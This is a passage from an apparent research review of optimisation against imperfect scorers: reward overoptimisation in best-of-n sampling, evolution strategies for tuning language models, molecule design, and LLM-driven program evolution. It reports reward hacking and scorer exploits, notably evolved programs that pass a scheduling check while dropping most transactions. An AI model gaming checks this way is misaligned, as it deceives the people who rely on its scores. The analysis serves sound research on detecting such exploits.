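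To test this, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they sampled up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached.

For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b·√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Five hundred times as much data increases √(log M) by only 40%. Plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation for that proxy, too close to √(log M) to tell them apart, so the evidence for the square root comes mainly from the two larger proxies.

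The same form fitted when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with an idealised version of reinforcement learning, which reweights the sampled answers in favour of those with higher proxy scores. They did not train a language model, so the result does not cover the steps by which real training moves a model away from its starting point.

Their theory covers the height of the peak but not the fall after it. The proxy in their proof gives each response its expected true reward given the data, so its average score for the chosen responses is correct, and stronger optimisation can never lower the average true reward. A trained reward model has no such guarantee. It extends patterns such as "longer is better" to responses unlike any in its data, and the true reward can then fall.

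### The highest-scoring answers in best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is simple enough to calculate exactly. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that its result depends on the reward model only through a function Q(u), the average true quality of answers at each score rank u, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. If all scores are distinct, the average true quality of the chosen answer is

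V_n = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

As n grows, the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates on the highest ranks. With 100 answers, about 63% of the weight is on the top 1%.

The table shows two invented cases. In both, quality equals the score rank for the bottom 99% of answers. In one, the entire top 1% is worthless. In the other, the top 1% is worthless except for the top 0.01%, which has a quality of 1.

| Answers drawn, n | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
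|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% worthless | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Top 1% worthless, except the top 0.01% | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

In the first case, a reward model that ranks 99% of answers correctly stops being useful after about ten draws. Its fault would barely lower its score on ordinary accuracy tests.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four ways the true reward can change as n grows: it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call reward hacking inevitable, but their list includes steady improvement. They also state that the true reward always has at most one turning point. The second row of the table is a counterexample, since quality there falls after ten answers and rises again after several hundred. The claim holds if Q has at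 most one turning point.

They also trained 44-million-parameter proxies on up to 80,000 comparisons from a gold model and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 questions. In some runs, the gold reward rose and then fell. In others, the proxy conflicted with the gold model from the start, and the best policy was not to select at all.

The same can happen when a question has a definite right answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as best-of-n draws more answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains such results as a competition between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. When scores are normally distributed, the wrong answers can win if their scores vary much more than those of the right answers.

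Suppose half of all answers are right. A reward model gives right answers an average score of 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers an average score of 0, with a standard deviation of 2. An answer that scores 1 is right 69% of the time, but this falls to 45% at a score of 3 and 1.5% at a score of 5. Although the model scores right answers higher on average, the highest-scoring answer in a large enough sample will almost always be wrong.

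Best-of-n is also a limited search. In the 100-bit example, a random string has about one chance in 10³⁰ of being all ones, while random local search finds that string in about 450 evaluations. A method that builds on its earlier results can reach candidates that no practical amount of random sampling would find, so a proxy that works well for choosing the best of 1,000 answers may still fail under hill-climbing or evolution.

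### Evolution strategies for tuning language models

Evolution strategies can tune the language model itself. In each round, the search makes a set of altered models by adding small random changes to all of the model's weights, and scores each one. It then adds a weighted average of these changes to the current weights, counting changes that scored above average positively and the rest negatively. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, made this work for models of up to 8 billion parameters with only 30 altered models per round. They report that the method is less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning.

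Their evidence comes from one experiment, in which they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer briefly. The reward depended only on an answer's length, and was higher the closer that length was to the length of the shortest correct answer. They compared evolution strategies with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. They ran each setting four times.

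| Method | KL penalty | Mean reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.86 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.35 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.59 | none |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.38 | none |
| Evolution strategies, smaller changes | none | 0.889 | 0.27 | none |
| Evolution strategies, larger changes | none | 0.919 | 0.81 | none |

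(The rewards and divergences leave out the runs with nonsense answers.)

With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced a few meaningless symbols of the right length, but it avoided this when the penalty was large enough. Evolution strategies had no penalty and never produced such nonsense in the eight runs shown. Eight runs are too few to establish a low rate, however. If evolution strategies produced nonsense in a quarter of all runs, eight runs would still show none about 10% of the time.

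Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies are less likely to exploit flaws in the reward because they optimise the average reward of many slightly different models. When one model exploits a flaw, similar models usually do not, so the average reward across them is low.

This would protect against some errors but not others. Suppose an exploit forms a narrow peak in the reward, shaped like a normal curve of width w in each of k directions, and the random changes have standard deviation σ. Averaging multiplies the height of the peak by

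(w²/(w² + σ²))^(k/2).

With w = σ and k = 10, only 1/32 of the height remains. But if the reward rises steadily in a wrong direction, averaging leaves that slope unchanged, because the higher rewards on one side of each point cancel the lower rewards on the other. A shared preference for long or apologetic answers may well be such a slope, and evolution strategies would then follow it as readily as any other method.

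The conciseness experiment cannot settle this, because its reward is a fixed rule about length, not a learned model. It also did not separately measure whether the answers were correct. Qiu and colleagues treat a low KL divergence as a sign that the model has kept its abilities, but comparing methods by KL divergence is no fairer here than it is between best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) later showed why in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn, using either evolution strategies or GRPO without a KL penalty. The two methods reached similar accuracy on each task, but evolution strategies changed the weights about 90 to 100 times as much.

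Most of that change is a random walk. Most directions in weight space hardly affect the reward, so the scores there are pure chance, but the average of N random changes still moves the model a little. Hoy and colleagues calculate that after T rounds with learning rate α, the squared length of the total change in a model with D weights is α²DT/N. For 4 billion weights, 30 altered models per round and their learning rate of 0.00075, the formula gives lengths of 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0.

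After the first task, evolution strategies had diverged less than GRPO on that task (0.21 nats compared with 0.38), which agrees with Qiu and colleagues. But training on mathematics with evolution strategies then shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats, compared with 0.01 under GRPO. By the end, the evolution strategies model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen by 3.7 points, while the GRPO model's had risen by 0.8. On a test of following instructions, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Some of the divergences varied widely between repeated runs.

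*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that earlier abilities decline as the divergence grows under evolution strategies, but it finds no clear connection between the two under GRPO. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a large change in the weights may change the model's behaviour only slightly. Both points make it difficult to judge side effects from divergence or weight distance alone.

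None of this shows that evolution strategies exploit learned rewards less than reinforcement learning does. A fair test would train both methods against the same proxy reward model and compare their gold rewards at equal proxy scores. It would also have to run long enough for at least one method to pass its peak gold reward.

### Molecule design against learned scorers

Chemists who design drugs by computer face the same problem. Testing whether a molecule acts on a particular protein is slow and expensive in the laboratory, so the search scores each new molecule by a classifier's estimate of the probability that it is active. The classifier is trained on molecules that chemists have already tested.

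Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, checked such searches with control models. They split the known molecules in two and trained the search's classifier on one half. They trained one control model on the same half with a different random seed, and a second on the other half. All three classifiers predicted the same property, so a truly active molecule should have scored highly on each of them.

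They ran three search methods, all of which work with many candidates at once:

- **A genetic algorithm** mutated molecules and crossed them over.
- **An LSTM hill-climber** used a neural network (a long short-term memory network) that writes molecules as text. In each round, it generated many molecules and trained further on the best-scoring ones. Despite its name, it resembles an estimation-of-distribution algorithm more than a climber with a single candidate.
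- **A particle swarm** moved many points through a numerical representation of molecules, drawing each point towards the best places that it and the rest of the swarm had found.

All three produced molecules that scored much higher on the classifier they had optimised than on the controls. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting features peculiar to one classifier and its training data. Neither crossover nor a large population prevented this. The study did not include a hill-climber with a single candidate, so it cannot show whether one would have done better or worse.

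Langevin and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* that the classifiers were at fault, not the search methods. The classifiers already disagreed about molecules in the original data, including those that one of them scored highly. The gap between optimisation and control scores could therefore appear even if the search methods did not exploit the classifiers' errors.

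This is the shrinkage effect from the optimiser's curse. Suppose two classifiers' scores have a correlation of 0.7 across ordinary molecules and follow a joint normal distribution. Molecules that score 3 standard deviations above the mean on one classifier will average only 2.1 above the mean on the other. A chemist who picked the top molecules from a catalogue would find the same gap. To show that a search does something worse, a study has to find a larger gap between the two scores for the search's molecules than for ordinary molecules with the same optimisation score.

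Langevin and colleagues found that when the classifiers agreed better on the original data, the searches produced molecules that scored highly on both the optimisation and control models. Their reply weakens the evidence that search methods exploit faults in one classifier, but it doesn't show that the molecules are active. Two classifiers trained on similar data can overrate the same kind of molecule, just as a gold model and its proxies can overrate the same kind of answer. Only a laboratory test of the molecules could then reveal the error.

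## Hill-climbing, sampling and evolution when language models write the candidates

The genetic algorithm in the molecule study altered its candidates at random. Since 2023, several research groups have instead used a language model, which reads a program and its score and writes an altered version. One edit can replace a whole method, whereas a mutation of a bit string usually changes only a bit or two, so the search needs far fewer steps. Researchers disagree about how much keeping a population still helps.

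### The FunSearch and AlphaEvolve loop

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which searches for programs that construct mathematical objects. The user writes most of the program, and the language model writes one short function inside it. In one task, the fixed part builds a set of vectors by considering the possible vectors in order of priority and keeping each one that breaks no rule. The language model writes only the function that sets the priorities. The score is the size of the finished set, which a computer can count exactly.

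Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, extended the idea to whole files with hundreds of lines of code. Their system repeats five steps.

1. Draw a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. Put the code and scores of these programs into a prompt that asks for an improvement to the parent.
3. Have a language model write the improvement, usually as a list of passages to replace.
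4. Apply the changes and run the user's scoring function on the new program.
5. Store the new program in the database with its scores.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model as the source of variation and the scoring function as the measure of fitness. The other parts of an evolutionary algorithm have counterparts too.

| Part | On bit strings | In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve |
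|---|---|---|
| Mutation | flips random bits | the language model edits the parent |
| Crossover | takes each bit from one of two parents | the prompt shows several programs, and the model may combine them |
| Selection | better strings become parents more often | better programs enter prompts more often |
| Elitism | the best string survives | the database keeps the best programs |

Selection can be strictly elitist. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores are added back to AlphaEvolve's database.

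Both systems are also designed to keep one successful program and its descendants from taking over the population. FunSearch divides its population into islands that evolve separately. It periodically clears the islands with the lowest scores and restarts them with programs from the better ones. AlphaEvolve's database draws on both islands and MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates into classes by features such as length and keeps the best in each class. A long program with a mediocre score can stay in the database if no program of similar length scores higher.

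These databases probably give less protection against fresh noise than the populations in the runtime proofs. A (1+λ) EA scores many exact copies of its parent, but a language model seldom writes the same program twice. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took 36 programs that had each set a new best score in a run and repeated the prompt behind each one ten times. For the median prompt, none of the ten new programs matched the original exactly. The AlphaEvolve loop also scores each program only when it is new, so a lucky score stays in the database.

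### Two simple methods against ShinkaEvolve

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether such systems need all these components. AlphaEvolve is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system with islands, rules for choosing parents, a filter against programs similar to earlier ones, and a method for choosing among several language models. They compared it with two methods that never use scores to choose parents.

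- **Independent sampling** sends the same prompt to the language model up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program.
- **Sequential sampling** asks for 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without errors, adds them and their scores to the prompt, and asks for 20 more. After ten generations it starts again from scratch. Six such trials produce 1,200 programs.

The nine test problems come from the AlphaEvolve paper. In circle packing, for example, the program has to fit 26 circles into a unit square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models, which was enough for 500 to 800 generations of ShinkaEvolve. The table includes AlphaEvolve's results for reference, although its budget is unknown and probably much larger.

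| Problem | Better if | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
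| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Sequential sampling did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and independent sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve beat both on the second autocorrelation inequality, Erdős' problem and circle packing. The two sampling methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because sampling can run many programs in parallel.

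ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so a few rows could easily change if it were run again. In a separate test with a similarly neutral prompt, it reached its usual best circle packing in one run out of three. But bias against ShinkaEvolve is unlikely to explain the result, because Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed the system, and one of the system's developers helped with the runs.

The prompt also mattered in that separate test. ShinkaEvolve found the best packing in all three runs when it used its own prompt, which contains expert hints about circle packing. The same hints made both simple methods slightly worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints correct mistakes particular to ShinkaEvolve. A comparison in which each system uses its own prompt may therefore measure the effect of the hints instead of the search method.

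How a person formulates the problem can matter even more. On the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and the three methods in the test all improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, a further improvement about twenty times as large as the first.

The pattern was similar under other limits. On ten programming-contest problems, with only 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions, with 24 hours for each, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in six. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE in only two, so building on earlier programs clearly helped there.

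### Choosing agent designs on a noisy exam

The scores in the nine mathematical problems are nearly exact. Gideoni and colleagues also studied a task with much noisier scores, designing agents. An agent here is a program that answers a question through a series of calls to a language model, for example by drafting an answer, criticising it and trying again. The scores are noisy because the model's answers vary from run to run.

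Gideoni and colleagues scored each design three times on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. GPT-4.1 nano answered the questions, and a design could call it at most ten times per question. ADAS, an earlier system for evolving agents, used up to 90 evaluations, ShinkaEvolve about 60 and independent sampling 50. The highest-scoring design from each search was then tested three times on AIME 2025. For comparison, they used a simple design, fixed in advance, that runs the model five or ten times on each question and returns the most common answer.

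Every design found by search scored more than 10% lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one. Majority voting lost only about 5%, probably because the 2025 exam was harder, and it beat all of those designs on the 2025 exam. The chosen designs also scored lower on the 2024 exam when Gideoni and colleagues ran them on it ten times, so part of their original scores had been luck. ShinkaEvolve's design and the one from independent sampling now looked equally good, with a 0.49 chance that a run of the first would beat a run of the second.

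The optimiser's curse is large enough to explain this. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a majority-vote score to half a percentage point takes more than 60 runs through the exam. Three runs would leave a standard deviation of at least 2.2 points. If 50 designs were equally good and their scores equally noisy, the best score among them would be about 5 points too high on average. Majority voting has no such bias because nobody selected it for its score. If the reported losses are in percentage points, 5 points for the harder exam and 5 for the curse add up to roughly the searched designs' loss.

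Gideoni and colleagues propose an evaluation cascade, which uses most of the evaluations on designs that might win. The search scores every design a few times, then scores the best fifth again with more runs. For 50 designs, three runs each plus ten more for each of the best ten make 250 runs, half as many as ten runs for every design. If the final choice uses only the new scores and the ten finalists are equally good, the winner's score is about 1.9 points too high instead of 5. AlphaEvolve also has an evaluation cascade, but it is designed to reject bad programs with little computation by running easy tests before hard ones, which does not by itself correct a lucky score.

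They also changed how the search compares the finalists, replacing the average score with the probability of dominance, which is the chance that a single run of one design beats a single run of each of the others. Suppose one design always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but loses nine comparisons out of ten. The new rule makes the choice less sensitive to a few extreme scores, but it also changes the objective. A designer who cares about the average over many runs would want the second design.

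With the cascade and the new rule, independent sampling found a design that beat all those from the earlier searches on the 2025 exam. The improvement suggests that fresh noise had caused much of the earlier loss. Some frozen error must remain, since 30 questions are a small sample and a design may happen to suit them. The search was expensive, with each evaluation typically costing $1 to $10, and the design it found did only about as well as majority voting with ten answers, which a person can write in a few minutes.

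### Hill Sampling

Sequential sampling keeps several programs and ignores their scores when it picks parents. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) instead keeps only the best program found so far. In each round, a language model writes λ separate edits of this program, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as well. Hill Sampling is a (1+λ) evolutionary algorithm with the language model as the mutation operator and λ set to 64 or 512. The search stores the current program's first score and never scores that program again.

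Beck and colleagues tested Hill Sampling on three of the nine problems above, with a different open model for each. Within each problem, the methods compared had the same number of model responses: 12,800 for circle packing, 38,400 for sums and differences of sets, and 5,120 for Erdős' problem. They ran each of the main methods three times per problem. Hill Sampling performed best on circle packing and Erdős' problem, while on sets the methods did not differ significantly. The table gives its best results, some of which come from longer runs. All the runs used eight H100 graphics processors.

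| Problem | Language model | Hill Sampling | AlphaEvolve | Responses until the result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | gpt-oss-20b | 2.635983 | 2.635863 | 7,168 | 4 h 33 min |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | OLMo-3.1-32B | 1.1095 | 1.1584 | 1,024 | 1 h 13 min |
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower) | Mistral-Small-24B | 0.380898 | 0.380923 | 35,840 | 12 h |

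The circle-packing result is a record among published methods, but it beats the previous record by less than a hundred-millionth. Beck and colleagues warn that, at this precision, whether a packing counts as valid can depend on the order of the computer's arithmetic. On Erdős' problem, another published method has reached 0.380876. The scorer for this problem also accepts a function whose integral is within 0.001 of the required value of 1. This tolerance is about fifteen times the relative margin over AlphaEvolve, so the margin needs an exact check.

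To see whether a population would help, they added parts of one to Hill Sampling on Erdős' problem:

- **Archives.** The search edited several of the best programs instead of one. In two further versions, it also edited earlier programs chosen at random or for being unlike the rest.
- **Crossover.** The prompt showed several high-scoring programs together, so that the model could combine them.
- **Separate populations.** Sixty-four groups of eight edits each developed on their own for four steps before merging.

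Each of these changes lowered the scores, as did adding the last run's output to the prompt or showing the model a history of its earlier attempts and their rewards. But Beck and colleagues chose Erdős' problem for these tests because it needs the fewest rounds of improvement. Archives and islands are meant to help a search that has got stuck, so they have little chance to help in a short one.

Hill Sampling may also need less diversity because the programs it produces do much of the searching themselves. The program behind the circle-packing record starts from 128 different layouts, improves each with a standard optimisation routine, and then makes small random changes. This last stage is labelled simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts worse solutions, but it is in fact hill-climbing because the code accepts only changes that do not reduce the sum of the radii.

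Storing the first score does no harm on these problems. A program that contains randomness may produce an excellent packing once and never again, but the designer wants the packing and can save it. The highest score in any run is therefore the true objective, apart from small tolerances in the scorer. With agent designs, a lucky score doesn't help because the designer has to run the design again. If Hill Sampling scored 1,000 equally good designs on three runs each through the exam, the highest stored score would be about 7 points too high. The design with that score would become the parent and block real improvements, as in a noisy climb that keeps first scores.

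### Why training the model did not help

Beck and colleagues also tested evolution strategies, the method Qiu and colleagues used for training, on the language model's weights, with 64 altered models per round. On circle packing, this raised the programs' average score, but the best single program came from a version with the learning rate set to zero. That version still altered the weights at random in every round but never used the results to update the model.

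A search for one excellent program depends on the upper tail of the scores, which training can shrink while it raises the average. Suppose scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of 1,000 programs averages 3.24. If training raises the mean to 0.5 but cuts the standard deviation to 0.7, the best of 1,000 programs averages only 2.77.

Two attempts to correct this did not make evolution strategies competitive. In one, each altered model wrote eight programs and was scored only on the best, so that training favoured high maximum scores. In the other, the search raised the sampling temperature (which makes a model's output more random) whenever the answers became too uniform. This kept the answers varied but did not improve the best score, so a loss of variety in the wording can't be the whole explanation.

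Random changes to the weights were also a weaker source of new ideas than ordinary sampling from the unchanged model, and Hill Sampling did better than both. The ranking of the noise levels is uncertain because each was tested only once.

### The case for elaborate populations

The best direct evidence for populations comes from FunSearch. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) reports experiments that removed one part of the system at a time and ran each version five times on the task of finding a set of 3,003 vectors. Finding the full set took about two million programs. The full system succeeded in two runs, and a version that showed the model one program at a time instead of two succeeded in one. Neither a version with a single island nor one that sampled from the original prompt without evolution succeeded in any run.

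Five runs per version are too few to tell whether using several islands helps. If one island worked as well as many, both successful runs would still come from the full system 22% of the time by chance. The average scores give stronger evidence that building on earlier programs matters. In the supplement's tests of random mutation in place of a language model, every run was still at least 240 vectors short of the full set after 50 million programs.

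Another argument concerns sample efficiency, the number of candidates a search needs. ShinkaEvolve's developers reported their circle-packing result after 150 generations, at a cost of about $12, whereas Hill Sampling's record took 7,168 responses. The results are hard to compare, because Hill Sampling used a small open model and ShinkaEvolve had expert hints in its prompt. Beck and colleagues don't claim sample efficiency and count hours instead. Their approach suits problems where scoring a candidate takes little computing. Novikov and colleagues allow for about 100 hours of computing per candidate, and at that rate 7,168 candidates would take more than 700,000 hours.

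However, elaborate systems do not always use fewer candidates. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on most of the contest problems with only 50 programs each. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of model responses, compared with millions for FunSearch, but it also uses stronger language models and longer prompts, so the population may account for little of the reduction.

Keeping a single program may be a handicap on the problem of sums and differences of sets. Hill Sampling stopped at 1.1095, matching ShinkaEvolve's result in the $20 test to four decimal places. Independent sampling, which never builds on an earlier program, reached 1.1237. Beck and colleagues point out that their starting program looks only at integers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and may contain integers in the millions. When they removed that program, switched models and added a hint that good sets are sparse,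 their search reached 99% of AlphaEvolve's score instead of 96%. The starting program may have led the climber into a local optimum, though the change of model could also explain part of the gain.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its island-based search beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. This does not show that such an elaborate system would beat a simple one. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) compares many search systems and, as Beck and colleagues summarise it, finds that no fixed design is best everywhere. It recommends dividing the budget among several designs and adjusting the shares during the search.

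Larger budgets might also favour populations. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres for the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, while no method with a $20 budget got beyond 438. But Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold at higher budgets. They cite a later study by George Tsoukalas and others in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding mathematical proofs on a budget of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

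### Where the improvements in a run come from

Pelleriti and colleagues studied how the searches progressed instead of comparing final scores. They recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each, across four evolutionary systems including ShinkaEvolve. The best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting program, so most of the budget went into branches that contributed nothing to it. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

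Much of the progress late in a run on mathematical problems came from adjusting numbers in the code. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and tuned their numerical settings with a standard optimiser, using only 24 evaluations each. In 13 of the 15 cases compared, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final best. A designer could therefore stop the evolutionary search early and tune the best program. Larger changes, such as a new algorithm or an added software library, were more likely to improve the score but were much rarer.

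These findings help explain why simple hill-climbing can keep up with population search. If a good result is only a few large edits away, the search rarely has to maintain many lines of descent for long. But the runs were short, and a search that continues for thousands of rounds may depend more on its archive.

The programming-contest tasks also had a frozen error, because the searches scored every program on the same public test cases. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the best programs on the contest's private cases. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that the public score rose while the private one fell. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private cases, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 despite a higher public score. There were only 30 pairs of runs and problems, which is too few to rank the systems.

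## Scorer exploits in populations of evolved programs

A program can score highly through a fault in the scorer without doing its task at all, whereas the overfitted contest programs in the previous section still attempted theirs. Such a scorer exploit is a frozen error, and the program's descendants can inherit it because an edit elsewhere in the code may leave it untouched. The best-documented case comes from two 2026 studies by one group at IBM Research.

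### A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) asked how a search should divide its budget between more runs and longer runs. They tested three strategies: OpenEvolve, which uses islands and an archive; EvoX, which also evolves its own rule for selecting parents; and AdaEvolve, an adaptive variant. They ran each strategy on five tasks, with 40 independent runs (seeds) of 200 iterations per task. GPT-5 mini wrote the programs, 8,000 for each strategy on each task.

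Two of the tasks were mathematical, circle packing and the Heilbronn triangle problem. The other three came from computer systems: serving language models (PRISM), broadcasting data cheaply (Cloudcast) and scheduling transactions.

In the scheduling task, a program has to order three workloads of 100 transactions each. Its score is 1,000,000/(1 + makespan), where the makespan is the time the schedules take to finish. The scorer first checks that no schedule lists a transaction twice, but it doesn't check that each schedule includes the full workload. A schedule that contains only transaction 17 therefore passes.

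| Strategy | Average score of one run | Best score in 40 runs | Makespan of the best program | Transactions it schedules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,255 | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,229 | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 4,766 | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's best program schedules one transaction from each of the three workloads and drops the other 297, which gives it a suspiciously high score. OpenEvolve's exploit is harder to spot because its program completes two workloads and drops about 45 transactions from the third. Its score is 13% above EvoX's, which could be mistaken for a real improvement.

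### How extra runs exposed the fault

Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the program with three transactions. According to Oved and colleagues, researchers usually report a single run of such a system and sometimes up to three. If one run in twenty finds the exploit, the chance of seeing it at least once is 5% with one run, about 14% with three and 87% with 40.

The extra runs also led to the exploit being selected. An exploit cannot spread between independent runs, so 38 of the 40 were free of this one. But researchers usually keep the highest-scoring program from all the runs, so a single exploit is enough to decide the result. With 40 runs per strategy, the ranking on this task followed the number of transactions that each strategy's highest-scoring program had dropped.

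The exploit may also have affected the single-run ranking. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, lower than the average for either of the other strategies.

### The ranking after the audit

The first study kept these scores so that its results would remain comparable with earlier work. The group checked the programs in a second study, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026). They went through each scheduling run in order and reran a program only if it would beat the best valid program so far, which took about six reruns per run instead of 200. They credited each run with its best program that scheduled all 300 transactions, and left out three runs in which all the top programs used the exploit.

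They compared the results with 8,000 independently sampled programs per task, which had to pass the same check. They also gave both methods the same number of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. An evolutionary prompt contains the parent program and part of the archive, so each new program uses 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. Independent sampling therefore gets about six times as many attempts from the same number of tokens.

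The table gives each strategy's scheduling score divided by that of independent sampling.

| Strategy | Before the audit | After the audit | 95% interval after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 5.06 | 1.02 | 1.01–1.04 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1.02–1.05 |
| EvoX | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.03–1.06 |

EvoX moved from last place to first, but the intervals overlap, so the audited scores do not establish a ranking.

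In 12 of the 15 pairs of strategy and task, evolution led independent sampling by at most 5%, and in one of these sampling was 1% ahead, which is within the margin of error. In the other three pairs, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution won by 23 to 28%. Oved and colleagues suggest that making a long series of improvements to a good program helps on this problem, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good.

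The audit changed these results more than adjusting for tokens did. After the audit, evolution's average advantage was 9% with equal numbers of programs and 7% with equal numbers of tokens. With the exploits left in, the average advantage with equal tokens would have been about 35%, almost entirely because of one program.

A margin below 5% can still be large, though. In circle packing, 4% separates a sum of radii of about 2.53 from one close to the record of 2.636. The comparison also covers only about a fifth of the programs that evolution produced, because the pool of independent samples was too small for a larger budget. Evolution's scores were still rising at that point, so its advantage might have grown.

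The choice of language model also affects the results. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the programs for the three systems tasks, evolution's average advantage at equal tokens was 30%, compared with 2% for GPT-5 mini on the same nine pairs. In the runs with Gemini, all 118 of the best programs scheduled every transaction, so no scheduling exploit won.

The audit corrects the scores but cannot undo the exploit's effect on the search. Once programs that use the exploit dominate the population, much of the remaining budget goes into editing them. To learn what the run would have found with a sound scorer, someone would have to fix the scorer and repeat the run.

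The other systems tasks had faults too. In 22 of 120 PRISM runs, the program with the highest score failed a check on the share of requests served, and the scorer accepted programs that served as few as 2%. The logs recorded this share, so Oved and colleagues could exclude such programs without running them again. In Cloudcast, the scorer calculated costs from network prices that the program itself supplied. One program with false prices had raised EvoX's advantage from 5% to 8%. Running it again reproduced the false cost, so Oved and colleagues found the fault only when they compared its prices with those of the real network. They found no exploits in circle packing or the Heilbronn problem, whose scorers check the output fully.

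### How one exploit takes over

In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. Oved and colleagues attribute the exploit's dominance to selection but do not report how it spread from parent to offspring. The way such systems choose parents suggests how it could have spread.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) lists official settings for OpenEvolve. The search has five islands with up to five programs each. It picks a parent from the top 20% by score with probability 0.7, and from the rest with probability 0.3. After every 50 new programs, it copies the top programs of each island to the neighbouring islands in a ring.

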